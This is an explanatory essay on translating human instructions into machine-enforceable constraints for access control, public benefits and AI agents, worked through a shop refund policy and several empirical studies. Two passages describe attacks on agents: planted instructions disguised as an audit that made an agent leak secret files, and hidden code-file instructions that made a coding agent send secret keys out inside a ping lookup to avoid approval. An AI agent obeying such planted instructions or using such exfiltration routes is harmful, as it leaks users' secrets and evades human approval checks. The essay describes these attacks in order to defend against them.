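# Translating human instructions into machine-readable constraints: what is lost, and how to check a language model's translation

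## What the translation step is and what can go wrong in it

Translating an instruction into a machine-readable constraint means rewriting what a person or institution has asked for in ordinary language as a rule that a computer program can apply without interpreting it. The constraint has a fixed format, such as an entry in a permission table, a policy statement or a logical formula. People use context and purpose to understand what an instruction leaves unsaid, but a program has only the fields and conditions written in the constraint. Access control in computer security, the automation of public benefits and the control of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) all depend on this step. Practitioners often call the result "policy as code" or "rules as code".

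### Where an instruction becomes a constraint

A hospital's management writes that only authorized medical staff may see a patient's record. An administrator turns the sentence into a condition on two fields, the type of record and the employee's job category, and an access-control program compares the two whenever somebody tries to open a file. NIST, the US standards institute, calls what management wrote a *natural language policy*. Its glossary uses the term for statements about access, in human terms, that "can be translated to machine-enforceable access control policies", which presupposes that a translation exists.

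In a welfare agency, legislators and policy staff write the eligibility rules for a benefit such as SNAP, the US food-assistance program, and programmers then translate them into the code that the eligibility system runs. 18F, a technology team inside the US government, reported in *Rapid implementation of policy as code* (2020) that this handover causes delay and leaves room for misinterpretation. Its remedy was to have policy and technical staff write the code together. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they encode them, in ways that neither the public nor the courts can review. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) describes authorities, service providers and vendors each translating the same law for their own systems, with inconsistent results. Language models now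 translate rules too, and *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, documents four experiments with them on SNAP and Medicaid rules.

An AI agent's limits go through the same step. A language model that answers customers cannot pay out money by itself. It issues a tool call, a request for another program to act, and a checkpoint between the two can stop it. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells such a checkpoint. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a security or compliance team writes rules in ordinary language, the service converts them into Cedar (AWS's language for access rules), and a gateway checks each tool call against the stored rules before letting it through.

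### A refund instruction and a careless translation

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent this instruction: "Refund up to $200 without asking. After 90 days refuse, unless the fault was ours. Be generous with long-standing customers, and ask a manager if anything looks like fraud." An experienced employee could start work with that. A translator in a hurry might write one line per sentence:

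```
allow refund  if amount <= 200
deny refund   if days_since_order > 90
allow refund  if customer_years >= 5 and amount <= 300
```

Assume that the program applying these lines works as Cedar does: it refuses whatever no line allows, and a matching "deny" defeats every "allow".

The $200 line keeps the amount but omits who may decide on larger refunds. "Without asking" implies that the agent should ask about a refund of $250, but the program refuses it. The line also fails to preserve the limit's purpose, which is presumably to cap what the shop can lose before a person looks at the case. It would let the agent refund $600 in three payments of $200.

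The 90-day line leaves out the exception for the shop's own mistakes. The instruction also didn't say when the 90 days start, and the translator chose the order date. A customer whose parcel arrived three weeks late would choose the delivery date.

"Generous" and "long-standing" are both matters of degree, and an employee would weigh one against the other. The translated line about long-standing customers instead adds exactly $100 at exactly five years, and the translator made up both numbers. In the same sentence, the instruction left cases that look like fraud to a manager's judgment. The translation omits this, which removes both the agent's discretion to notice something odd and the manager's authority to decide.

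The instruction can be called high-density and the constraints low-density. The employee can decide a great many cases from the instruction's 29 words because they already know the shop, its products and its customers, and can guess what the limits are for. The constraints use only three fields: the amount, the age of the order and the length of the customer relationship. Any two requests with the same three values get the same answer, whatever else is true of them. Density here is only a description, with no unit for measuring how much denser the instruction is than its translation.

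### Comparing what each one allows

Of all possible refund requests, each with all the facts about it, let *I* be the set that the instruction lets the agent pay on its own, and *C* the set that the constraints let it pay. A request that the agent should pass to a manager is not in *I*, and is in *C* only if the translation has gone wrong. A perfect translation makes *C* equal to *I*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, calls this standard mutual entailment, which means that the source text and the formal policy agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. The paper adds that nobody can check this agreement directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and that any automatic procedure for judging it is only probably right.

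Over-permission and over-restriction can occur in the same translation. Over-permission means that *C* contains requests outside *I*, so the program pays when the agent should refuse or ask under the instruction. Over-restriction means that *I* contains requests outside *C*, so the program refuses a customer whom the shop wanted to pay.

Faithfulness and coverage concern the boundaries that produce these sets. The instruction divides requests at $200, at 90 days, between the shop's faults and other people's, and between ordinary and suspicious claims. A translation is faithful if every boundary in the constraints has a basis in the instruction. It has full coverage if every boundary in the instruction appears in some constraint. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use both terms this way in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* to check rules that a language model has translated.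 They look for a formal rule that expresses each requirement and a requirement that supports each formal rule.

The careless translation fails on all four counts.

| Failure | Refund request | Under the instruction | Under the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $290, day 10, customer for six years | Ask first; no sentence raises the limit to $300 | Pay |
| Coverage | $180, day 5, third "lost parcel" at one address this month | Ask a manager | Pay |
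| Over-permission | $600 claim, split into three payments of $200 | Ask first, if the limit exists to cap losses | Pay all three |
| Over-restriction | $120, day 100, the shop shipped a broken item | Pay | Refuse |

A missing clause can make the shop pay out too much, as when the translation drops the fraud clause, or too little, as when it drops the exception for the shop's own faults. The number of missing clauses therefore doesn't show who will bear the cost.

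Checking faithfulness and coverage line by line also doesn't guarantee that the sets match. Suppose the translator notices the missing exception and adds a line that allows refunds up to $200 if the shop was at fault. The translation now passes both checks on this point, because the exception has a line and that line is based on the instruction. But the customer with the broken item still gets nothing on day 100, because the 90-day "deny" overrides the new "allow". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the exception has to go into an "unless" clause on the prohibition itself. The prohibition then stops applying to such cases, and the $200 permission can take effect.

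*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a software specification sound if it rejects no correct behavior and complete if it rejects incorrect behavior. Soundness corresponds to having no over-restriction, and completeness to having no over-permission.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors arise before anyone writes a constraint, because the translator misreads the instruction or the instruction has no settled meaning yet. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes code that keeps one copy, and the code looks correct until someone who wanted the other result runs it. "Be generous" can also be read in several ways. It could mean raising the $200 limit,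 extending the 90 days, or using a friendlier tone without giving any extra money. Only the shop can decide which; Lahiri treats the user as the sole authority on whether a specification is correct.

A common remedy is to have the author remove vague terms before translation. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against "when the amount is reasonable" and recommends "when the amount is less than $10,000"; it also wants every rule to name who may act. This makes translation much easier, but the loss now happens earlier, when the author replaces "reasonable" with a number, and is harder to see. The English sentence and the Cedar rule can then match exactly, so comparing them will reveal no loss, even though neither still contains what "reasonable" was meant to cover.

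Other errors occur because the constraint language can't express an instruction, even when everyone agrees on what it means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "sensitive" and "harmful" as examples of terms whose meaning depends on context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages, and "looks like fraud" is surely another. The split refund is easier to handle. A rule against it has to account for earlier payments, but a Cedar policy evaluates each request on its own. A more careful translator would not have helped with plain Cedar; somebody had to extend the language or send such cases to a person. AWS has since released Dogwood, a further language whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

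That leaves faulty translation, where the instruction is clear and the language can express it, but the constraint is still wrong. Palumbo and colleagues list three forms: a translator may omit a clause, add a rule that the source does not support, or misstate a condition. AWS's own teaching material, *Understanding Cedar policies*, misstates a condition in an example. The requirement says refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the program refuses a refund of exactly $500. Cedar could have expressed the right condition with one more character. The explanation under the rule repeats the mistake, giving the limit as "less than $500".

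The same wrong refusal can have any of these causes. Suppose the program refuses a customer on day 100 whose item arrived broken. Perhaps the shop never decided whether damage by its courier counts as "ours". Perhaps it did decide, but the order record has no field for fault and the constraint language cannot refer to anything outside that record. Or perhaps the field exists and the translator skipped the clause. The first problem requires asking the manager, the second requires changing the system, and the third requires correcting a line of the translation. Palumbo and colleagues similarly note that a failure in their own checks may indicate a translation error or an ambiguity in the source.

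### Why people translate at all

The alternative is to put the instruction in the model's prompt in ordinary language and rely on the model to follow it. This keeps the context and the room for discretion. The argument for fixed constraints is that they offer things a prompt cannot.

A fixed rule is predictable. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* stresses that Cedar returns the same decision for identical requests, regardless of the order in which it evaluates the rules. A language model can behave differently when given the same request twice, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that even a model set to run deterministically can take a prohibited action if an attacker changes its input.

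People can also audit a fixed rule by reading it before use and reading the logs afterwards. AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a log of every enforcement decision. Citron's objection limits this advantage, because an audit of the code shows which rule the program applied but not whether it matches the one the legislature or the shop adopted. The OECD consultation addresses this by keeping encoded rules linked to the legal text, which remains binding, and by leaving discretionary elements visible as such instead of silently turning them into fixed rules.

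For AI agents, the most influential argument for translating instructions into formal constraints is that a program outside the model can enforce them. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by now old model, a document to summarize and email. The document contained planted instructions, disguised as a compliance audit, to send secret files to an outsider. With a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With a monitor that checked each action against formal rules, no files were sent in any of the five trials, and the agent still completed its legitimate emails. The difference is large, but five trials is a very small test.

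Their customer-service experiment is closer to the refund case. The researchers translated airline and retail rules on cancellations, refunds and payments into Datalog, a logic language, and tested three stronger models with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. The agents kept the written policy in their prompts throughout, so the constraints supplemented the instruction. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, adding formal rules cut the attackers' success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agents completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, against 83.7% with prompting alone. Over-restriction probably accounts for some of that difference.

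Constraints are also not fully separate from the model, because a constraint can give the wrong result if the model supplies a wrong value. In AWS's refund example, the 90-day rule reads the order date from the tool call, which the model fills in. By contrast, a customer's tier in the same article comes from a login token that the model cannot alter.

It is unclear whether fixed rules suit agents at all. *Machine-readable governance* (2026), from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, points out that an agent can move from reading a file to querying a database within seconds, and that data may end up being used for something other than the purpose it was collected for. The institute has started a project to find out whether existing rule vocabularies can express limits on what data may be used for. Enforcement also cannot make up for what the translation lost. Palumbo and colleagues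 state that if a policy omits a required condition, their monitor cannot recover it, and their formal guarantee assumes that the policy matches what the user intended.

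## Settling what the instruction means before encoding it

Somebody has to decide what an instruction covers before anyone writes it as a constraint. Otherwise, a program can enforce the constraint without error and still apply a rule that nobody chose. Ordinary sentences leave more of this undecided than their writers usually notice. Language models sometimes pick one reading without saying that others were possible, as people did long before language models existed. Several experiments in which people did all the translating show how much they have to decide and how easily they overlook it.

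### How many tickets for one drive

Programmers can encode even a speed limit in very different ways, although applying it only means comparing two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti gave 52 programmers a file of speed limits and the speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer on an hour-long commute. Working alone, each programmer wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

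The speed limit defines when a car is speeding, but not how many offenses a minute of speeding amounts to. An officer with a speed gun rarely faces that question, because they take a reading and write a ticket. A sensor in the car takes readings continuously, so the programmer has to decide whether each reading above the limit is an offense or an unbroken run of them is a single offense, and whether a longer run is worse. The car also went over the limit on the route's hills, even with the cruise control set exactly at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would ticket that driver.

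Some of the spread came from the assignment. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. It reports, without figures, that the letter-of-the-law programs in particular wrote far more tickets than a human officer would. The range from no tickets to one per reading therefore reflects differences between the briefs as well as between the programmers. But an agency that gives a contractor only the statute also leaves the contractor to choose the brief.

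The researchers also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), an account of the paper's presentation, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. The researchers warned against leaving such choices to outside contractors, because someone with rule-making authority should decide the small details.

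The tolerance that officers allow is one detail that nobody wrote down. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislatures made some laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion", so perfect enforcement changes what those laws do. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which somebody had to choose. The researchers propose that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detecting an offense, should deliberately keep human judgment at another, such as deciding the penalty.

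### A bankruptcy statute and fifteen teams

The programmers in the speeding experiment had no legal training, so an obvious remedy is to add a lawyer to the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024). They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts a person still owes after going bankrupt. Each team had to build a web questionnaire for debtors that determines whether the excerpt applies. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

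The excerpt covers debts from fraud, domestic support such as alimony, and student loans. Student loans survive bankruptcy unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that courts interpret case by case. But the structure of the list is not in dispute. It treats each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs an answer about each.

Thirteen of the fifteen tools got this undisputed part wrong or gave incomplete advice. These were eight of the nine tools built by computer scientists alone and five of the six built by teams with a law student. Some tools stopped asking questions once the user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that a student loan might be forgiven. Others linked the subsections and in effect told people they could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. One pair of computer scientists remarked that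 this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text said.

The law students generally understood the statute, but problems arose when they explained it to the computer scientists. Five of the six mixed teams worked from an outline, a flowchart or something similar, and many of these documents were vague about where to go after a "yes" or how to handle a person with two kinds of debt. The computer scientists guessed at what was missing and then treated the document as the authority. When one law student pointed out that the tool skipped a question, the programmer answered that any problem must be in the outline, and the team changed nothing.

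The two kinds of team made different mistakes with "undue hardship". None of the nine computer science teams recognized that the phrase was ambiguous. Six repeated it to the user as a question, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as unforgivable. All six law students saw the ambiguity, and five of them resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter, because they believed a program needs sharp boundaries. Most US courts ask, among other things, whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people above it. The sixth student refused to encode the phrase and had the tool send users to a lawyer.

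Six of the fifteen tools were therefore harsher than the courts, and five of those six came from teams with legal training. Escher and colleagues ask whether encoding tends to make rules harsher in general. One phrase in one statute can't establish that, but it is plausible because a threshold is easier to program than the circumstances that might lead a judge to be lenient.

Every team tested its tool, but nobody noticed the legal errors because the computer scientists ran the tests and looked for software bugs. A tool can give wrong legal advice without having any bugs. The computer scientists had spent a median of seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a public advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record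 its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted use on a public website, and none accepted use by court clerks.

Only two teams produced a correct structure. In one, a computer scientist looked up the provision and corrected a partner's misreading of it. In the other, the law student kept returning to the statute, asked how the program's files worked, and wrote the instructions in a form close to code, while the computer scientist asked questions about the court cases. Two successes are too few to prove a method, and the participants were mostly students who had at most five hours. Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large projects with experienced staff. Still, adding an expert evidently wasn't enough when the expert handed over a diagram and left the rest to the programmer.

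### Agreeing on terms before writing rules

People with legal training can still encode the same text differently. For *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into Turnip, a logic language. In Turnip, a coder first defines terms, mostly statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into if-then rules. In the first week, the assistants worked separately on four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then worked separately on other sections of the Act.

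To measure how similar two coders' files were, the researchers divided the number of items the files had in common by the average number of items per coder. They measured this again after cleaning the files by standardizing capitals and tenses, dropping words like "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
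|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures count matching text, so they exaggerate the disagreement. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written in Turnip as one rule or two, and both versions always give the same result. Cleaning alone raised the first week's figure for terms from 4.3% to 39.6%, so much of the difference was in spelling and style. The benefit of the meeting is also hard to isolate, because the sections differed between the weeks, there were only three coders, and people who work from a shared list of terms will naturally use the same terms. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) summarizes the copyright research as showing that coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. That holds for the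 terms, but fewer than four in ten rules matched even after the meeting and the cleaning.

Some of the differences did affect meaning. One coder made "research or study" a single condition, while another split it into many conditions that always kept research and study apart. An Australian court had considered the two separately, so the single condition risks losing that distinction. The same section of the Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. "Shall" makes considering them compulsory, but only two of the three coders recorded an obligation.

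A high similarity score would not have exposed either problem. If all three had merged research with study, they would have matched perfectly and still disagreed with the court's reading. Witt and colleagues therefore add a separate step they call legal alignment. The coder reads the provision, then the Act around it, then considers what Parliament wanted to achieve, and then returns to the wording to encode it. The coder then tests the encoded rule, for example against decided cases.

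### Rules people follow but do not write down

Some gaps come from the people who write instructions, not just from those who translate them. Cuellar, Siu and Shah measured this in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025). They showed 35 people eight arrangements of red, green and blue objects in a box, all built to satisfy the same twelve rules, and left them to work out the patterns. Each participant then packed the box eight times in the same way, described the patterns in ordinary language, and wrote them in a formal language that the researchers had just explained.

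An algorithm inferred each person's rules from the eight arrangements that person had made. It kept a rule if all eight satisfied it and random placement would rarely have produced that result. The table shows the share of participants for whom the algorithm found each kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | In their own arrangements | In their ordinary-language description | In their formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
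| Where one color sits relative to another | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its color | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object fits into a corner made by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Red and green objects stay inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

The last row is the most useful for anyone who writes instructions. Most participants kept the objects inside the box, but almost nobody mentioned it, presumably because it seemed too obvious. A program given only their written rules could leave objects on the table. When the researchers generated new arrangements, participants agreed that the ones based on their demonstrations matched what they had done, but disagreed that the ones based on their formal rules matched.

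The study has limits as a model of real instructions. The patterns came from the researchers' examples, not from anything the participants wanted to achieve. The participants were also new to the formal language, which must account for part of the last column. Cuellar and colleagues also concede that matching a sentence to a formula takes judgment. For instance, among the participants who wrote that objects "cluster" around a corner, some always placed the objects against the walls, while others only put them nearby.

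The refund instruction has the same kind of gaps. It doesn't specify that the money should go back to the card used for the purchase, or that the agent shouldn't refund the same item twice, and a shop owner would be unlikely to think of writing either.

### Which rules can be encoded

Legal scholars disagree about whether careful work can remove these problems or whether some rules should stay out of code. Escher and colleagues describe Harry Surden's influential "variable determinacy thesis", that a program can represent an area of law if the officials who apply that law have so little leeway that their decisions are predictable. Personal income tax is the usual example. Some writers go further and expect code to cover all law, partly by getting rid of ambiguity. Critics such as Mireille Hildebrandt answer that code suits only "the mechanical application of disambiguated rules", and that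 most law depends on institutions that keep reasoning about what it means. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, accepts that some forms of rules as code could strengthen legal protection, but insists that law must leave room to interpret and contest what a rule means in a particular case.

Tax does provide evidence for Surden's view. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that Mlang, software that runs the French tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018, which lawyers had written for the tax administration. But the administration had an answer ready for each case, so someone had already interpreted the rules.

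The bankruptcy experiment weakens the thesis more as practical advice than as theory. Two teams encoded the determinate part correctly, so it can be done, but thirteen teams failed, so choosing a determinate rule doesn't make the translation safe. Escher and colleagues add that laws are not labeled as determinate or indeterminate, and their computer scientists never noticed which part was which.

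The speeding experiment raises a different difficulty, which is that whether a rule is determinate depends partly on how it is enforced. The same speed limit is determinate for an officer with a speed gun but open to interpretation for a program that receives continuous readings, so changing the method of enforcement can raise new questions. Even tax rules leave such questions open. Robohub reports that Surden, who moderated the conference session on the speeding paper, said there that tax-preparation software involves many judgments and design decisions, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

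The critics can point to the five law students who knew what the courts had said about hardship and still encoded something harsher. Their deeper objection is that even a perfect encoding of today's reading would make it harder for anyone to argue for a different one later, and no experiment on error rates can show whether that is acceptable. Vagueness is also sometimes deliberate. Witt and colleagues note that it lets courts apply a statute to situations its drafters did not foresee.

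A middle course is to encode what is fixed and send the rest to a person. The copyright coders did a version of this when they marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note to consult the case law, as did the bankruptcy team that sent users to a lawyer. This meets much of the critics' objection, provided that the person can really decide and the program waits for the answer. It also suits a shop, where the manager can answer questions and change the rule the next day.

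### Working through the refund instruction

For these reasons, the translator should work out on paper what the instruction means before writing any constraint. The first step is to split the instruction into numbered requirements, each of which the agent could follow or break independently of the others. Witt and colleagues recommend splitting finely at first, since a coder can merge conditions later, though they warn that some people split too much. An exception, for example, should stay with the rule it limits, so that nobody encodes it as a separate permission that the rule overrides.

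Each requirement needs a written record of who acts, what they do and to what, under what conditions, with what exceptions, and how strong the instruction's wording is.

| No. | Actor | Action | Object | Condition | Exception | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Refund without asking | A purchase | $200 or less | None stated | May |
| 2 | Agent | Ask first (whom?) | A refund | Over $200 | None stated | Must (implied) |
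| 3 | Agent | Refuse | A refund | After 90 days (from when?) | The fault was the shop's | Must |
| 4 | Agent | Be generous (how?) | A customer | Long-standing (how long?) | None stated | Should |
| 5 | Agent | Ask a manager | A claim | Anything looks like fraud | None stated | Must |

Requirement 2 is only implied, and giving it its own row lets the author confirm or reject it. The strength column guards against the copyright coder's mistake with "shall". It also shows that requirement 4 is weaker than the requirements around it, which matters if generosity toward a customer conflicts with the 90-day rule.

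The next step is to list the rival readings and, for each pair, find a request that would be handled differently under each. If no such request exists, the readings differ only in wording and nobody needs to choose between them.

| Question | One reading | Another reading | Request that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the $200 cover? | One order | All of a customer's refunds in a month | Two refunds of $150 on separate orders in one week |
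| When do the 90 days start? | On the order date | On delivery | Ordered 95 days ago, delivered 74 days ago |
| Whose fault is "ours"? | The staff's only | Also the courier's and the manufacturer's | Factory defect, day 100 |
| What does the exception do? | Lifts the refusal, but the $200 limit still applies | Entitles the customer to a full refund | Wrong model sent, $450, day 100 |
| What can generosity change? | Only the tone | The 90-day rule | $80, day 95, customer for twelve years |
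| Does lateness or suspicion come first? | Refuse late claims outright | Ask a manager about any suspicious claim | Altered receipt, day 120 |

People leave out what seems obvious to them when they write instructions, so the wording alone is not enough. The object-placement study suggests also asking for examples, such as the shop's last fifty refund decisions, including some that the staff found difficult. These may show that the money always went back to the original card. But a pattern in past decisions is only a possible rule. If all fifty customers happened to complain by phone, the shop presumably doesn't want to refuse those who write. Any pattern found in the examples therefore goes on the list of questions.

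Each question then goes to someone with authority over the rule. For the shop, this is the manager who gave the instruction, or the owner if the answer changes how much money is at risk. Asking about the separating requests is better than asking about the words, because a manager may have no definition of "generous" but will know whether to pay $80 on day 95.

Public agencies often cannot get a final answer on what a statute means before they encode it. In Australia, as Witt and colleagues explain, only the courts can settle the meaning conclusively, and they cannot advise anyone before a real dispute arises. An agency can therefore only adopt a reading provisionally, record its reasons, and change the code if a court disagrees. Mistakes at this stage can be very expensive. Legal errors in Australia's automated welfare-debt system, known as robodebt, led the government to demand hundreds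 of thousands of debts that people did not owe. The resulting class action led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

Suppose the shop's manager answers all the questions. The requirements might then read:

1. The agent may refund up to $200 per order without asking, counting earlier refunds on the same order.
2. The agent must ask a manager before refunding more than that.
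3. The agent must refuse a refund more than 90 days after delivery, unless the shop, its courier or the manufacturer was at fault. In those cases requirements 1 and 2 apply as usual.
4. If a customer of three years or more asks too late, the agent must pass the request to a manager instead of refusing it.
5. The agent must pass any claim that looks like fraud to a manager, however large or late it is. An altered receipt always counts, and so does a third lost-parcel claim from one address in a month.
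6. The agent must send the money to the original means of payment, and never refund more than the customer paid.

Neither the three years in requirement 4 nor the five years in the careless translation came from the instruction, but the manager chose the three years and knows what effect they have. The list should record who made each decision, when, and which words of the instruction it interprets, so that a later checker can tell a decision from a mistake. Requirement 5 names two signs of fraud and, as the manager wanted, leaves the others to the judgment of whoever handles the claim. The list should mark those other signs as a matter of judgment, or a programmer may later mistake the two examples for a complete definition.

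## Choosing a constraint language and measuring what it cannot express

The six requirements that the shop's manager settled are still sentences. To enforce them, the shop needs a constraint language and records with the right fields. The language and the records both limit how good any translation can be, and the shop can calculate part of that limit before anyone writes a rule.

### The smallest possible number of errors

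Two requests with the same values in every recorded field get the same decision, as in the careless translation. If the shop should pay one and refuse the other, any constraint will give the wrong decision for one of them.

To count these unavoidable errors, the shop can take past requests for which it knows the right decision and sort them into groups with matching fields. Suppose group *g* contains *p* requests that the shop should pay and *r* that it should refuse. A constraint can pay the whole group and make *r* errors, or refuse the whole group and make *p* errors. The better choice is wrong only about the minority, so the least possible error is the sum of the minorities:

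```
minimum errors = sum over all groups g of min(p_g, r_g)
```

Statisticians call the corresponding quantity for a classifier the Bayes error. Paying a random share of a group doesn't help, because the expected number of errors then lies between *p* and *r*. If "ask a manager" is a third answer, the minimum number of errors for a group is its size minus the number of requests with the most common right answer.

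Suppose the shop has 100 requests older than 90 days. The shop was at fault in 30 of them, but no field records fault, and the requests don't differ in any other field that matters. They therefore form one group, and the shop makes the fewest errors, 30, by refusing them all. Refunding them all would make 70 errors.

This count weights all errors equally. Suppose instead that a wrong refusal costs the shop $250, mostly in lost future business, and a wrong refund costs $80. The shop's minimum cost for each group is then the smaller of $250 × *p* and $80 × *r*.

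| Rule for the 100 late requests | Wrong refusals | Wrong refunds | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 30 | 0 | 30 | $7,500 |
| Refund all | 0 | 70 | 70 | $5,600 |
| Follow a fault field that is right 70% of the time | 9 | 21 | 30 | $3,930 |
| Follow a fault field that is right 90% of the time | 3 | 7 | 10 | $1,310 |

Refunding everyone makes more than twice as many errors as refusing everyone but costs $1,900 less. At these prices, refunding everyone is cheaper whenever the shop is at fault in more than 80/(80 + 250), or about 24%, of late requests. To choose between the two, a manager only needs to know whether the share is above or below 24%.

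A field that is right 90% of the time saves $4,290 compared with refunding everyone, so finding out who was at fault is worth up to about $43 per request. Even the 70% field is useful, because it leaves as many errors as refusing everyone but more of them are the cheaper kind. Adding a field cannot raise the minimum, because a constraint does not have to use it.

The calculation can also mislead. If the records contain exact amounts and times, almost every request is in a group of its own and the minimum error falls to zero. Only a constraint that lists the past requests one by one would reach zero, and it would be useless for new requests. The shop should therefore group requests by boundaries it might use, such as above or below $200. Someone also has to supply the right decision for each request, and if the manager and the owner disagree about what counts as the shop's fault, some of the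 measured error comes from their disagreement.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a security flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that shows the same problem as the refund example. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which normally tests a connection. Attackers hid instructions in a code file that told the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address that `ping` looks up. A rule that checks only the command's name can't distinguish this from an ordinary connection test, so it has to block both or allow both unless somebody adds the address to the fields it checks.

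### Exporting permissions without their conditions

The refund figures are invented, but *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) measured a loss of this kind in a real enforcement program. Next Generation Access Control, a NIST standard, stores a policy as a graph whose nodes are users, resources and the categories they belong to. A link labeled "read" from "doctor" to "patient record" lets every doctor read every patient record. A prohibition has the same form and overrides any permission for the same action.

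The researchers used a language model to help turn 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference-management systems into such graphs. They then loaded them into the Policy Machine, NIST's reference implementation of the standard. The Policy Machine can't check conditions. If a sentence allows students to register until a deadline, the exported policy allows them to register at any time and keeps the deadline only as a comment. For this reason, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) granted more than the text did.

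The researchers therefore tried a second version, the strict export. It loads a permission into the Policy Machine only if the permission has no condition. The others go into a separate file, each next to its condition and the sentence it came from, and the application has to check them itself. Of 390 test requests, the Policy Machine denied 23 that it had granted under the first export and granted none that it had denied. It gave the expected answer to all 390 under both exports, but the researchers derived those answers from the graph, so this score doesn't measure how well the graph matches the sentences.

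The strict export is too restrictive instead of too permissive. Unless the application handles the deadline, students can't register before it either. Both exports keep conditional prohibitions in the Policy Machine, where they apply all the time. Habib and colleagues give "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes" as two rules that their template can store without a conflict. In the Policy Machine, the prohibition would lose its "after" condition, override the permission and stop every student from registering.

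Habib and colleagues recommend the strict export for deployment, but refusing by default is cautious only if wrong refusals do little harm. Their recommendation is reasonable for medical records, since nobody can undo a disclosure, although a wrong refusal in an emergency could be worse. For the shop, the equivalent is to refuse every late request, which was the more expensive choice.

The 13.7% is a share of permissions, so it doesn't measure how often anyone would misuse one. It also leaves out other losses. The export turns both "must" and "may" into permissions, so the Policy Machine never checks that anyone has carried out a duty. The researchers' template can't express quantities, such as the shop's $200 limit.

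### What the main languages can express

A more expressive language loses less of the instruction, but it usually allows fewer guarantees about the finished rules. The main languages differ mostly in how they balance expressiveness against guarantees.

Cedar can test conditions and compare amounts, so it avoids much of the Policy Machine's loss. *Cedar* (Branscombe, 2026) describes it as a language and a formally verified engine, meaning that its developers have proved mathematical properties of the software that applies the rules. NVIDIA is adopting it for OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts what AI agents can do. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons: Cedar is an open standard, it offers a path to rules about sequences of events, and comparison of its policies is "decidable". Decidable here means that a program can always determine whether a new policy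 allows anything that an old one did not. This check is called a containment query, and *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies the idea to agents whose permissions change during a long job.

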